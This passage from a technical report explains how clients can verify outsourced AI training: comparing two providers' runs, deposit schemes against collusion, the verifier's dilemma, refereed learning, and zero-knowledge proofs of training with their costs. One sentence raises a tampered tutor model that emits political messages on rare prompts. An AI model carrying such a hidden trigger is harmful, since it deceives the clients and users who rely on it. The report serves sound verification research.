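The last factor doesn't apply if there is no dispute. Arun and colleagues report a slowdown of around 60% for Llama-3.1-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on NVIDIA's A100. Their detailed results give 67% for training and 58% for running the finished model. Two training runs therefore take as much GPU time as 3.3 ordinary ones (2 × 1.67), or 3.5 with a dispute. The slowdown is larger for other combinations of model and GPU.

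| Job | Time with RepOps | Two providers | With a dispute ($N$ = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Llama-3.1-1B on an A100 (40 GB) | 1.67 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to Llama-3.1-8B on an A100 (80 GB) | 2.26 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Training DistilBERT (66 million parameters) on an A100 (40 GB) | 4.12 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| Training Llama-3.1-1B on a T4 (16 GB) | 4.74 | 9.5 | 10.0 |

These figures all compare RepOps with ordinary 32-bit training. Companies usually train language models with 16-bit numbers, which is faster, so a client would pay a larger multiple of the normal price than these figures show. At Open-1B's speed, a fifth of normal, two runs would cost as much as ten ordinary ones. This is still far less than a cryptographic proof, which Arun and colleagues say costs at least ten thousand times as much as the computation.

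Two providers with the same type of GPU can use deterministic software instead of RepOps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured slowdowns of 1.6% to 8.2% for such software, so two runs would take between 2.03 and 2.16 times the GPU time of one ordinary run. Requiring the same type of GPU would leave the client with fewer providers to choose from, and a defect in that type could affect both runs.

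Eight of the Verde paper's nine authors work at Gensyn, which offers training on a network of computers with many different owners and so has a commercial interest in convincing clients that they can rely on strangers' hardware. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that Verde and RepOps are already in use in Judge, where users can verify a model's judgements in a prediction market. Judge only runs finished models, which is a much smaller task than training them. Gensyn presents Verde as suitable for training too, but its account of Verde's current uses mentions only Judge.

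### When both providers are wrong

Refereed delegation gives the client no protection if neither provider is honest. If the two deliver different false models, the referee proves one of them wrong and accepts the other. If they deliver the same false model, the hashes match and nobody starts a dispute.

Two providers are very unlikely to produce the same 70 billion wrong numbers by chance. But they could collude, which Dong and colleagues consider the biggest problem with using only two providers. They propose a contract that sets the providers against each other. Both providers pay a deposit before they start. If their results differ, a trusted third party repeats the task, and a provider that cheated loses its deposit. An honest provider gets its fee and its deposit back, plus what remains of the cheater's deposit after the third party takes its fee.

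Suppose the start-up pays each provider 10,000 dollars, training costs each provider 8,000, the third party charges 21,000 and each deposit is 30,000. The table shows what the first provider earns. "False" means that it delivers a made-up model that the two providers have agreed on.

| First provider's choice | If the second is honest | If the second delivers the false model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2,000 dollars | 11,000 dollars |
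| False | −30,000 dollars | 10,000 dollars |

Together the two providers earn most by colluding, but each can do better by secretly training the model properly. This is also how the prisoner's dilemma works: two suspects would both benefit from staying silent, but each does better by confessing. Honesty is always the better choice if the deposit is larger than the cost of the training plus the third party's fee. Here that total is 29,000 dollars, most of it the fee for repeating the whole task. With a referee that repeats only one operation, a deposit of little more than 8,000 dollars would be enough.

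The providers can make collusion worthwhile again with a secret contract between them. Each pays a further deposit, which it loses if it delivers anything but the agreed false model, and the provider that proposed the scheme pays the other a bribe. With the figures above and a bribe of 1,000 dollars, secret deposits of just over 40,000 dollars make collusion the best choice for both.

Dong and colleagues counter this by rewarding a provider that reports the collusion to the client, if the other provider does cheat. The informer can still deliver the false model, which lets it keep its deposit under the secret deal, and the client's contract exempts it from the penalty for doing so. Only one provider can benefit from reporting, and a provider that makes a false report pays a penalty. Any provider that proposes a secret deal must then expect its partner to accept the deal and report it. Dong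 and colleagues prove that under these rules, two providers who care only about money will do the work honestly.

The proof assumes that no outsider pays the providers. Like other deposits, the providers' deposits may fail against a political group, because the start-up doesn't know how much the group is willing to spend. Dong and colleagues argue that a cloud company is more likely to cut corners than to attack a client for no reason. Their argument seems right for skipped training steps but less so for deliberate tampering.

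Two honest providers can also both return wrong results because they depend on the same supplier. Arun and colleagues mention the risk that both rent machines in the same data centre, where an intruder or a dishonest employee could alter both runs. Both providers also have to use the RepOps library. If an error in the library produced the same wrong sums on every machine, the hashes would match, and a referee using the same library would also find nothing wrong.

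Such common causes can easily be a bigger risk than two separate failures. If each provider independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are dishonest is 0.25%. Adding a 2% chance that somebody has compromised a shared supplier raises the total to about 2.2%, nine times as much. A client should ask both companies whose machines they use before paying for a second run.

Random hardware faults are less of a problem for the client, because they almost never affect two runs in the same way. But as in an audit, they can make an honest provider lose a dispute. Dong and colleagues treat deliberate and accidental errors alike because evidence of intent is hard to collect.

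### Copying and the verifier's dilemma

The second provider can also skip the training and submit a copy of the first provider's model, if it can get one before the deadline. The client then pays for a second run that never happened, and any cheating by the first provider goes unnoticed.

Having both providers commit to their answers before revealing them makes it harder for one to copy the other. Each provider combines the hash of its model with its name and a secret random string, and sends the client a commitment to the result. The providers reveal their models only after both commitments have arrived. Without the name, the second provider could submit a copy of the first one's commitment, wait for the first to reveal its string, and then reveal the same string.

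*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) protects against copying by deriving the random seed for training from the trainer's identity, so a stolen model doesn't match the thief's seed. This works if an auditor replays the run with the trainer's seed, but two honest providers would produce different models because their seeds would differ.

Sealed answers can't stop the first provider from privately sending its model to the second. The second may accept it, especially if it expects the first to be honest. The temptation to skip checking is known as the verifier's dilemma. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) describes how it arose in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network whose members were supposed to check one another's computations. At the time, members were paid for being the first to solve a puzzle but not for checking. Anyone who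 skipped a long check could start on the next puzzle sooner, so false results could enter the record.

Zhao and colleagues explain why better deterrence doesn't solve the problem. If checks work well, no trainer who cares about money will cheat. A checker who knows this can report "correct" without looking and will almost always be right. But if all checkers do this, trainers can safely cheat again. Zhao and colleagues prove that if checking costs anything and the checker reports only "correct" or "false", no system of payments can make honesty the best response for both the trainer and the checker. When the trainer is honest, a careful checker and a lazy one send the same report and receive the same payment, but only the careful one bears the cost of checking.

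A reward for exposing false results helps only if there are enough of them. Let $C$ be the cost of replaying one interval and $B$ the extra payment for finding a fault. In the basic version of the scheme by Zhao and colleagues, a checker does best to skip the work whenever the share of dishonest trainers is below

$$\frac{C}{B}$$

If a replay costs $100 and the reward for catching a cheater is $10,000, checking loses money on average when fewer than one trainer in a hundred cheats. Raising the reward lowers this threshold but never reduces it to zero.

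Zhao and colleagues address this by giving the checker something to find in honest runs too. The training record contains deliberate, harmless deviations, which they call flags. The checker earns a bonus for each flag it reports, and it has to replay the training to find them. The false intervals that a regulator could plant to test auditors serve the same purpose, but flags let a client reward good work on an ordinary order.

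A second provider that doesn't know the first one's answer has to submit a complete result, and it can't produce the correct hash without doing the training. The proof by Zhao and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to such a provider. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) describes a payment scheme, also based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which computing truthfully is the only stable choice for providers who care about money. As long as the providers respond to these incentives, the client only has to check that their answers match.

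Comparing results depends on the providers not sharing their answers, so it helps if they don't know about each other. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) proposes that the client and the trainer agree on a randomly chosen checker. This makes it harder for the trainer to arrange a deal with the checker beforehand, and prevents the client from choosing a friend who will report a fault so the client can avoid paying. Both the trainer and the checker receive a reward for exposing the other.

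For the start-up's order, the client could place the same job with a second company without telling either about the other. This is much less practical for the largest runs. If only four companies in the world can do the job, the trainer can ask the other three whether they were also hired to do it.

A client that keeps the second order secret can also save money by comparing only some of its orders. Providers must still use RepOps for every order, since they don't know which ones the client will compare. At a slowdown of 67%, comparing one order in twenty would cost an average of 1.75 ordinary runs per order, instead of 3.3 for comparing all of them. As with spot checks, the client then needs a large deposit from the provider to deter cheating.

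Gensyn describes another cheaper variant, a spot check in which the second provider replays one randomly chosen interval and the trainer risks a penalty much larger than its fee. The client can make sure the second provider does the work by sending it only the checkpoint from the start of the interval and asking for the hash of the checkpoint at the end.

### A competitor in place of an auditor

Srivastava and colleagues consider two kinds of auditor. One is a non-profit organisation that may lack the computing resources to offer training as a service, and the other is a second company that offers this service. They also imagine a client having two competing companies audit each other.

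The second company already has the GPUs, the software and staff who know how training runs go wrong. It can start at short notice, whereas a non-profit might have to rent a cluster and hire engineers for a single order. It also has a commercial reason to expose its rival's mistakes, while a non-profit that depends on the trainer for computing resources has a reason not to. A rival might make false accusations, but the referee can detect these. If the first company cheated, the client already has a correct model from the second.

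However, this check reveals more to a competitor than many clients and trainers will want. The start-up would have to give its teaching material to two companies instead of one, and either might use it to build its own tutor. A trainer that fine-tunes its own closed model has even more reason to refuse a rival than to refuse an ordinary auditor. It is very unlikely to give a rival a model that cost 100 million dollars so that a customer can check a 10,000-dollar order, but it might show the weights to a non-profit with good security and no products of its own.

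Comparing two providers' results works only if both start from the same model. If two companies each fine-tune their own closed model, the results will have different hashes whether or not anyone cheated. The method therefore suits openly published models such as Llama, or models that the client owns.

Competition doesn't guarantee independence either. Dong and colleagues note that colluding companies are often competitors seeking extra profit. Two large providers that regularly check each other's work may find it convenient to overlook each other's shortcuts. The non-profit has less to gain from colluding. It can also examine whether the data was suitable, which a second provider following the same instructions has no reason to do.

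### Judging a model instead of a run

Competing parties can also help a client check a property claim. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, consider someone who must choose the more accurate of two models but can run very few tests. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact. To check one prediction, researchers may have to produce and purify the proteins and then examine them with an electron microscope.

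Without help, a researcher who wants to know the models' error rates to within one percentage point needs on the order of 10,000 such tests. In refereed learning, two better-equipped parties, at least one of them honest, run the tests instead. In the simplest version, the researcher runs at most one test. The researcher draws the test cases at random and sends them to both parties, who report the true answers and each model's predictions. If the reports agree, the researcher can use them, because at least one comes from an honest party. If they disagree, the researcher checks one disputed value and from then on uses only the figures of the party that was right about it.

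Random test cases don't help much in comparing two very good models. If one is wrong on one input in a million and the other on two, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no errors. Canetti and colleagues therefore draw test cases only from inputs on which the models disagree. These may be too rare for the researcher to find, so the two parties find them, and the protocol prevents a dishonest party from influencing which ones the researcher receives. The researcher still makes only one test. If every input counts equally and each answer is either right or wrong, the chosen model's error rate is almost certainly at most slightly higher, in relative terms, than the better model's. With only one party to help, the researcher would have to know the true answer for nearly every possible input.

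The work this requires of the two parties may grow exponentially with the size of the input. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this growth, even if everyone can see the models' weights, as long as certain well-known problems are as hard as computer scientists believe. Parties that already know something about how the models work can sometimes do much less work.

The start-up could use the simpler version if two providers delivered different tutors and neither had kept a training record. Each provider would argue for its own model, and the start-up would have to check only one disputed answer itself. Canetti and colleagues prove their results assuming one party is honest, but suggest that such methods often also work when both are selfish and want opposite outcomes. The start-up would learn which tutor answers algebra questions more accurately but not how either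 was trained, and a tutor that produces political messages in response to a few rare prompts could still win.

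## Cryptographic proofs of every training step

A client that trusts neither an auditor nor a second provider can ask the trainer for a proof of training. The trainer attaches the proof to the finished model, and the client checks the proof with a short program on its own computer. Nobody has to repeat the training, and the trainer doesn't have to show anyone its weights or data. But producing the proof takes far more computation than the training did.

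The trainer first expresses every training step as equations between whole numbers. The client then tests these equations at random points, where even one false number in the whole run would almost certainly show up. Checking the equations one by one would take the client about as long as training the model.

### Turning a training step into equations

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for a large prime $p$. Results that reach $p$ wrap around to 0, as hours do on a clock, and $p-3$ stands for −3. The systems described below use primes with about 77 digits. Field arithmetic involves no rounding, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result.

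Training uses fractions, so the trainer has to scale them up to whole numbers. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) multiplied every number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and rounded the result, which turns 0.5 into 32,768 and 0.001 into 66. Multiplying two scaled numbers applies the scale twice, so the trainer then has to divide by it once.

With a scale of 100, for example, 1.5 × 2.25 becomes 150 × 225 = 33,750. The trainer writes this as 100 × 337 + 50 and continues with 337, which stands for 3.37. It also proves that the remainder, 50, lies between 0 and 99. Without this range check, it could write 100 × 300 + 3,750 and continue with 300.

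For one layer of a simple network, a training step consists of five equations:

$$Z = XW, \qquad X' = \mathrm{ReLU}(Z)$$
$$G_W = X^\top G_Z, \qquad G_X = G_Z W^\top$$
$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\, G_W$$

In the forward pass, the program multiplies the layer's inputs $X$ by its weights $W$ to get $Z$. It then applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, and sends the result to the next layer. In the backward pass, the program uses $G_Z$, the gradient for $Z$, to calculate the gradient for the weights, $G_W$, and the gradient it passes back to the previous layer, $G_X$. The symbol ⊤ means that rows and columns swap places. The last equation updates the weights, with $\eta$ as the learning rate. Optimizers such as Adam need further equations for their running averages.

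### Checking a matrix product at a random point

Most of the computation is in the three matrix products. Suppose a layer has these inputs and weights, and the trainer claims that their product is $Z$:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The client picks two random numbers, say $u = 2$ and $v = 3$. It blends the two rows of $X$ into one by taking $1-u$ times the first row plus $u$ times the second, and blends the columns of $W$ in the same way with $v$:

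$$-1 \times (1, 2) + 2 \times (3, 4) = (5, 6)$$
$$-2 \times (5, 7) + 3 \times (6, 8) = (8, 10)$$

Multiplying these two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. If $Z$ is correct, blending its rows and then its columns must also give 100. Blending the rows gives (67, 78), and blending the columns then gives −2 × 67 + 3 × 78 = 100.

If the trainer had written 51 instead of 50, the client would have got 106. The client would miss this error only if $u$ or $v$ were 0, which is extremely unlikely when it draws them from a field with a 77-digit prime. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this argument to any false matrix. The mismatch between the two sides is a nonzero polynomial in the random numbers, and such a polynomial, if its degree is low, is zero at only a tiny fraction of all points.

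So far, the client still has to see both matrices and process every entry. The sumcheck protocol moves this work to the trainer, which now has to show that 40 + 60 = 100. It sends the client a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are the two terms of the sum:

$$g(x) = (5 + x)(8 + 2x) = 40 + 18x + 2x^2$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the first factor goes from 5 to 6 and the second from 8 to 10. The client checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 100$. It then picks another random number, say $x = 4$, and computes $g(4) = 144$. It asks the trainer for the values of the two factors at $x = 4$, receives 9 and 16, and checks that 9 × 16 = 144. A trainer that had claimed 106 would have had to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the random choice of $x$ would almost certainly expose the false claim.

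The client knows that 9 and 16 are correct because the trainer committed to both matrices beforehand. The trainer used a polynomial commitment, which lets it reveal a blended value at one chosen point, with a short proof that the value is right, while keeping the rest of the matrix secret. The polynomials sent during a sumcheck would also reveal some information about the weights, so the systems hide these too.

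Each round of the sumcheck halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes twelve rounds. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 69 billion multiplications. To check the result, the client needs only twelve short polynomials and one value from each of the three matrices.

In practice, the two parties don't have to exchange messages. Whenever the protocol calls for a random number, the trainer hashes everything it has put in the proof so far and uses the result. It can't know the number before it has fixed those values, and anyone can recompute the hashes later. With this technique, called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, the trainer can produce the whole proof as a file that anyone can check.

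### Sign bits and lookup tables

ReLU needs a different method, because it depends on whether a number is negative, and sums and products don't show this directly. Sun and colleagues write each entry of $Z$ in binary. With four bits, of which the first stands for −8, the number −3 is 1101, because −8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = −3. The first bit, $b$, is 1 if the number is negative and 0 otherwise, so the equation $x' = (1-b)z$ gives the output of ReLU, which is 0 for −3. The same bit is used in the backward pass to set the gradient to 0 for negative numbers. The trainer also proves that every bit is 0 or 1, by showing that it satisfies $b(b-1) = 0$ as $b$ does, and that the bits, multiplied by their place values, add up to $z$.

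Language models contain more complicated functions, such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles these with public tables that list the correct output for each possible input. The trainer proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table, without revealing which ones it used. The client chooses a random number that is used to combine each pair into a single value, so the proof only has to handle lists of single numbers.

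Suppose the table contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the trainer used 2, 3 and 3. The trainer commits to its own values $s_i$ and to the counts $m_j$, which show how often it used each table entry $t_j$. Here the counts are 0, 1, 2 and 0. The client then picks a random $\beta$, and a sumcheck verifies that

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the left side is 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4 and the right side is 1/3 + 2/4, so both equal 5/6. (In a finite field, 1/3 is the whole number that gives 1 when multiplied by 3.) If the trainer had used a 5, which isn't in the table, the two sides would agree for very few values of $\beta$. The trainer has to fix the counts before it learns $\beta$.

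The exponential function in softmax has too wide an input range for a single table. Liao and colleagues split each input into five digits and use one table per digit, which works because $e^{a+b} = e^a \times e^b$. With two decimal digits, for example, $e^{-37}$ is $e^{-30} \times e^{-7}$, so two tables of ten entries each can replace one of a hundred. The five actual tables have 65,536 entries each, or 327,680 in total, while a single table for the same range would need about 10²⁴.

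### Combining thousands of steps

If the trainer proved every step separately, the client would have to check thousands of proofs. Sun and colleagues reduce this work by stacking similar operations. The trainer commits to the values on both sides of each ReLU, so it can prove the layers and steps in any order. It can therefore treat all matrix products of the same size as one larger product with an extra dimension.

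Without stacking, a proof for the test network took 49 seconds per step. Stacking the layers within each step reduced this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 1,024 steps reduced it to 0.86 seconds. But the trainer has to keep the values from all the stacked steps until it finishes the proof. If the start-up's trainer updated every weight of Llama-70b, storing 1,024 copies of the weights as 32-bit numbers would take about 287 terabytes.

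*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) instead presents Kaizen, a system that uses recursion. Checking a proof is a computation, so the trainer can prove that it has checked one. After step 500, for example, Kaizen produces a single proof that step 500 was correct and that the trainer has a valid proof that steps 1 to 499 were correct and produced the weights that step 500 started from. The client checks only the last proof, whose size does not depend on the number of steps.

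A trainer can also prove the steps separately and merge the proofs in pairs until one is left. For 10,000 steps, this takes 14 rounds of merging. The trainer can finish sooner by splitting the work across more machines, though the total computation stays about the same.

### What an accepted proof establishes

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, spell out the claim that their system proves. The client has a hash $h_0$ of the starting weights, a hash $h_T$ of the final weights, a commitment to the dataset $D$, and a hash of the training program, which includes the optimizer, the learning rates and the rules for choosing batches. If the client accepts the proof, the trainer must know batches and optimizer states for which

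$$H(\theta_0) = h_0, \qquad H(\theta_T) = h_T, \qquad B_t \subseteq D$$
$$(\theta_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = \hat{U}(\theta_t, s_t, B_t, r_t) \quad \text{for } t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, and $\hat{U}$ is the declared training step $U$ calculated in fixed-point arithmetic (scaled whole numbers). The batches must also follow the declared rules.

This is much stronger evidence for the procedure claim than a spot check. The steps connect the starting weights to the final ones without a gap, so a trainer that changed the weights between any two steps could not produce a valid proof. The start-up only has to hash the model it received and compare the result with $h_T$.

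A client that uses the model through a programming interface can't do this and would need another proof for each answer, showing that the answer came from the committed weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the fastest existing system takes about 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

The proof hides the weights and the data, but the client has to know which equations it is checking. In the systems described here, those equations reveal the structure of the network, which a company may also want to keep secret.

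### What the proof leaves out

Like the other checks, a proof of training can't show that the data were good. The start-up knows its own teaching material and can compute the commitment to it, but a regulator who receives only the commitment learns nothing about the texts.

Akgül and colleagues let the trainer label each text with its source, licence and subject. The trainer can then prove, for example, that it used no more than an agreed number of medical texts in each pass through the data. But the proof can't show whether the labels are correct, so a text labelled as licensed may be unlicensed.

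The proof also works for any random seed, so a trainer that may choose the seed can train several models and deliver the one it likes best, with a valid proof. The system by Akgül and colleagues has a public mode, in which anyone can work out the batches from a shared seed, and a private mode, which hides which texts went into each batch. In either mode, the client should insist on a seed that the trainer couldn't choose or predict.

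Another problem is that these proofs use fixed-point arithmetic, while GPUs normally train with floating-point numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the proofs therefore verify a different computation from the one the GPU performed. If a trainer ran the training in floating point and then repeated it in fixed point for the proof, the two runs would produce different models, just as runs on two types of GPU do. Only the fixed-point model would match the proof exactly, so the client would have to accept that one.

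The fixed-point model may be slightly worse. In experiments by Akgül and colleagues, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 2% to 3%, while scores on language tasks changed by at most 0.2 points. By default, they keep 14 binary digits after the point, so the smallest positive number is about 0.00006 and a weight change of 0.00001 would round to zero. They expect that larger models may need 20 digits.

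The system built by Akgül and colleagues also replaces softmax with an approximation and accepts small deviations at each step. This makes the proof easier to produce, but they acknowledge that loose tolerances weaken the guarantee.

### From logistic regression to language models

Early proofs of training covered only very simple models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system for logistic regression that Sanjam Garg and colleagues published in 2023. A logistic regression model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A bank could use one to estimate the chance that a borrower will repay a loan. According to Sun and colleagues, the 2023 system's proof relies on a technique called MPC-in-the-head. The trainer simulates several parties who compute the result together, each with only a share of the data, and the client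 inspects the records of some of them.

Later systems prove the training of much larger models:

| System | Model and data per step | Proving time per step | Size of the proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (Sun and colleagues) | Image classifier, 10 million parameters, 64 images | 0.86 seconds | 8.7 kB per step | 0.19 seconds per step |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Image classifier, 10 million parameters, 16 images | 15 minutes | 1.63 MB for the whole run | 0.13 seconds for the whole run |
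| zkLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters, one text | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 for commitments | Commitments of 136–233 MB per step | 1.9–3.7 seconds per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Small add-on to a language model, 2,048 tokens | 16.8–31.2 seconds | 4–6 MB for the whole run | Less than 0.2 seconds for the whole run |

Sun and colleagues tested zkDL on an eight-layer network, using one NVIDIA A100 GPU. At the speed in the table, proving 10,000 steps would take 2.4 hours. The client would receive 87 MB of proofs and commitments and need 32 minutes to check them.

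Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on a reduced version of VGG-11, an image classifier. At 15 minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days on one machine, but the client could check the whole run in 0.13 seconds. The two systems prove the training of different kinds of network, so these figures don't show how much of the extra time comes from recursion.

Other papers quote a proving time of 22 minutes for Kaizen, which comes from the first version of the Kaizen paper, from February 2024. That version reported a 1.36 MB proof that took 103 milliseconds to check. The extended conference version of July 2024 has the figures in the table and adds measurements for merging proofs in a tree. Its 15-minute figure replaces the older one, and Liang and colleagues still cite it in 2026.

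zkLoRA, which also goes by the name VeriLoRA, was the first system to prove fine-tuning steps for large language models. It covers LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside some of them. For an original matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, for example, a LoRA add-on of rank 8 has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. But the data still passes through the whole model, so the proof has to cover that computation too.

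At 250 seconds per step, proving 1,000 training steps of the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13B would take about 69 hours. This excludes the commitments, which Liao and colleagues report take another 554 seconds per step. If the two times should be added together, 1,000 steps would take more than nine days. Each of these steps processes only one text, while ordinary fine-tuning usually processes several per step.

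zkLoRA also produces a set of proofs instead of a single short one. For 1,000 steps of OPT-13B, the client would need about an hour to check them and would have to receive 233 GB of commitments, more than the 140 GB of the start-up's entire model. If the proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, each step for Llama-70b would take 72 minutes.

Verifiable Fine-Tuning appears to solve most of these problems. At the reported speeds, 1,000 steps would take 4.7 to 8.7 hours, and the client would receive one small proof. But Akgül and colleagues describe their proof software only as a "modern SNARK/STARK stack with native recursion", so their results are harder to judge than those for zkDL and zkLoRA, whose code is public.

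### A thousand times the cost, or 500,000 times?

Estimates of the extra computation differ widely. Xia and colleagues put zkLoRA's proving time at about a thousand times the time the training step takes, but this leaves out the commitments, which would roughly triple the figure for OPT-13B. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as the work it proves.

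In the working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a training step takes about 500,000 times as much work as running it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite this estimate as the prevailing one but don't give the calculation behind it. It is at least plausible for a system like Kaizen, because an ordinary training step for such a small network probably takes a modern GPU a few milliseconds, and a 15-minute proof takes a few hundred thousand times as long. The estimate seems much too high for zkDL and zkLoRA.

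Even at the lowest of these figures, proofs would be too expensive for most commercial training. If the start-up's training costs $8,000, a proof at a thousand times that would cost $8 million. A proof for a $100 million run would cost $100 billion at the same rate, and $50 trillion at Baker and colleagues' rate.

Proving every training step would take too long even for a small language model. Open-1B was trained in 80,957 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving them one after another would take 843 days, even if each took no longer to prove than a step of a classifier with less than a hundredth as many parameters. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques, so they prove only how well the finished model performs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving a sample of the steps.

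### What the client still has to trust

Besides the mathematics and the software, the client has to trust the people who wrote the specification. For the mathematics, Liao and colleagues give an upper limit for the chance that the client accepts a false computation:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{m\,d_{\max}}{|\mathbb{F}|} + \frac{C}{|\mathbb{F}|} + \varepsilon_{\text{binding}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of sumcheck rounds, $d_{\max}$ the highest degree of the polynomials, $C$ the number of values the trainer looks up in tables, and $|\mathbb{F}|$ the size of the field, about 2²⁵⁴. Even with a trillion lookups, the second term is about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵. The last term is the chance that the trainer opens a commitment to a false value, and keeping it small depends on an unproven assumption.

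zkDL and zkLoRA assume that the discrete logarithm problem is hard. To commit to a number $n$, the trainer publishes a value built from $g^n$, where $g$ is a public element of a mathematical group. Calculating $g^n$ is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from it to $n$. A trainer that could do so could also open commitments to false values.

With the best known methods and the group that Sun and colleagues use, this would take around 2¹²⁸ operations, about nine trillion times as many as it took to train Llama 3.1 405B. A large quantum computer could solve the problem much faster. Proof systems that use only hash functions avoid this risk.

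Some systems also need a trusted setup. Before anyone can use KZG, a common type of polynomial commitment, somebody has to choose a secret number, publish values calculated from it and destroy the number. Anyone who kept it could later prove false statements. A group can generate the number jointly, and the setup is then secure as long as one participant is honest. Akgül and colleagues suggest KZG for checking limits on types of data, such as medical texts. zkDL and zkLoRA use Hyrax, a commitment that needs no trusted setup.

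Errors in the proof software are probably a bigger danger than a breakthrough in mathematics. If a programmer forgot the range check on remainders, the client's program would accept 300 instead of 337 in the multiplication above. Secrecy makes such errors harder to notice, because only the trainer can see the numbers. The client can ask experts to inspect the code, but then it has to trust them.

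Someone also has to translate the start-up's contract into equations. Allen and colleagues point out that a user may have reason to doubt whether a program reflects what they wanted, even if it runs exactly as written. If the start-up lets the trainer write the specification, it should pay an independent expert to read it, because a proof can't reveal a badly chosen learning rate. Other clients with similar orders could reuse the specification and share the expert's fee.

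### Who pays

The trainer pays nearly all the cost of a proof and will add it to the price. A single short proof like Kaizen's lets every client and regulator check the run in a fraction of a second, so each additional checker costs almost nothing, unlike an additional auditor who reruns the training. But even if a proof cost only a thousand times as much as training, it would cost as much as about 600 full reruns by an auditor with the highest slowdown Srivastava and colleagues measured.

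Proofs are already affordable for some small models. The loan classifier that the bank ordered may need no more than 10 million parameters, the size of zkDL's test network. The bank could then get a proof within hours, without the trainer revealing its data. Two rival governments that can't agree on an auditor have a stronger reason to want a proof, but the models they would most want to check are among the largest, and no state could pay for a proof of every training step.

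## Cryptographic proofs of a sample of steps or of the result

A trainer can make a proof practical to compute by proving only how well the finished model does on a test, or only a few randomly chosen parts of the training run. Either way, the client again needs an auditor, to choose the test or the sample.

### Proving a test score

Liang and colleagues designed zkLLMPoT to prove a test score without revealing the model. Suppose the start-up's trainer tunes its own closed model and keeps the weights, and an auditor wants to know how well the model handles algebra. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the average error in predicting the next token of a lesson, and a range of acceptable scores. The trainer translates the network and the measure into equations and commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test texts, which it must not do before the trainer has committed,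 and sends them to the trainer.

The trainer runs the committed model on the test texts and sends back the score and commitments to the output of every layer. It then proves the score by working backwards through the network. For the last layer, a sumcheck turns a claim about the layer's output into one claim about its weights and another about its input. That input is the output of the layer before, so the trainer repeats this step until it reaches the test texts. The auditor checks that the claims are consistent from layer to layer, that the weights match the commitment and that the texts are the ones it sent. It accepts if the proof is valid and the score lies in the agreed range.

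If the trainer knew the texts before committing, it could train the model on them. For the same reason, the auditor needs new texts for every new version of the model.

The trainer can answer other questions about the same model by changing only the last few equations. Liang and colleagues suggest comparing the model's error on texts about two groups of people, or testing whether it refuses harmful requests. An auditor could also ask for the error on a single text, since an unusually low error may mean the model memorised that text during training.

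### What the timings cover

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check any of these proofs in less than half a second. Proving time also grows more slowly than model size, with a 104-fold increase in parameters making it only 8.3 times as long.

Liang and colleagues calculated these figures by timing the main operations separately, not by timing complete proofs. They ran each operation on one NVIDIA A100 GPU, using artificial numbers in matrices of the right size. They added up the times according to how often each model uses each operation, and estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. The totals therefore cover only the operations they measured.

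The times also leave out committing to the weights, which the trainer has to do only once per model. This took another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. At the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, it would take about half an hour for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Each proof covers a single text of 512 tokens. If the auditor tested one of the smaller models on 1,000 algebra questions and each needed its own 50-second proof, the trainer would need about 14 hours to produce the proofs. A score of 90% on that many questions would still be uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

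### A good score from an unknown run

The "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", but the proof doesn't show how the trainer obtained the weights. It would be just as valid if the trainer had stopped early, added undeclared data or bought the model from someone else. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not cover the backward pass, but they still compare their proving times with the 15 minutes that Kaizen needs per training step. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because Kaizen proves that training took place.

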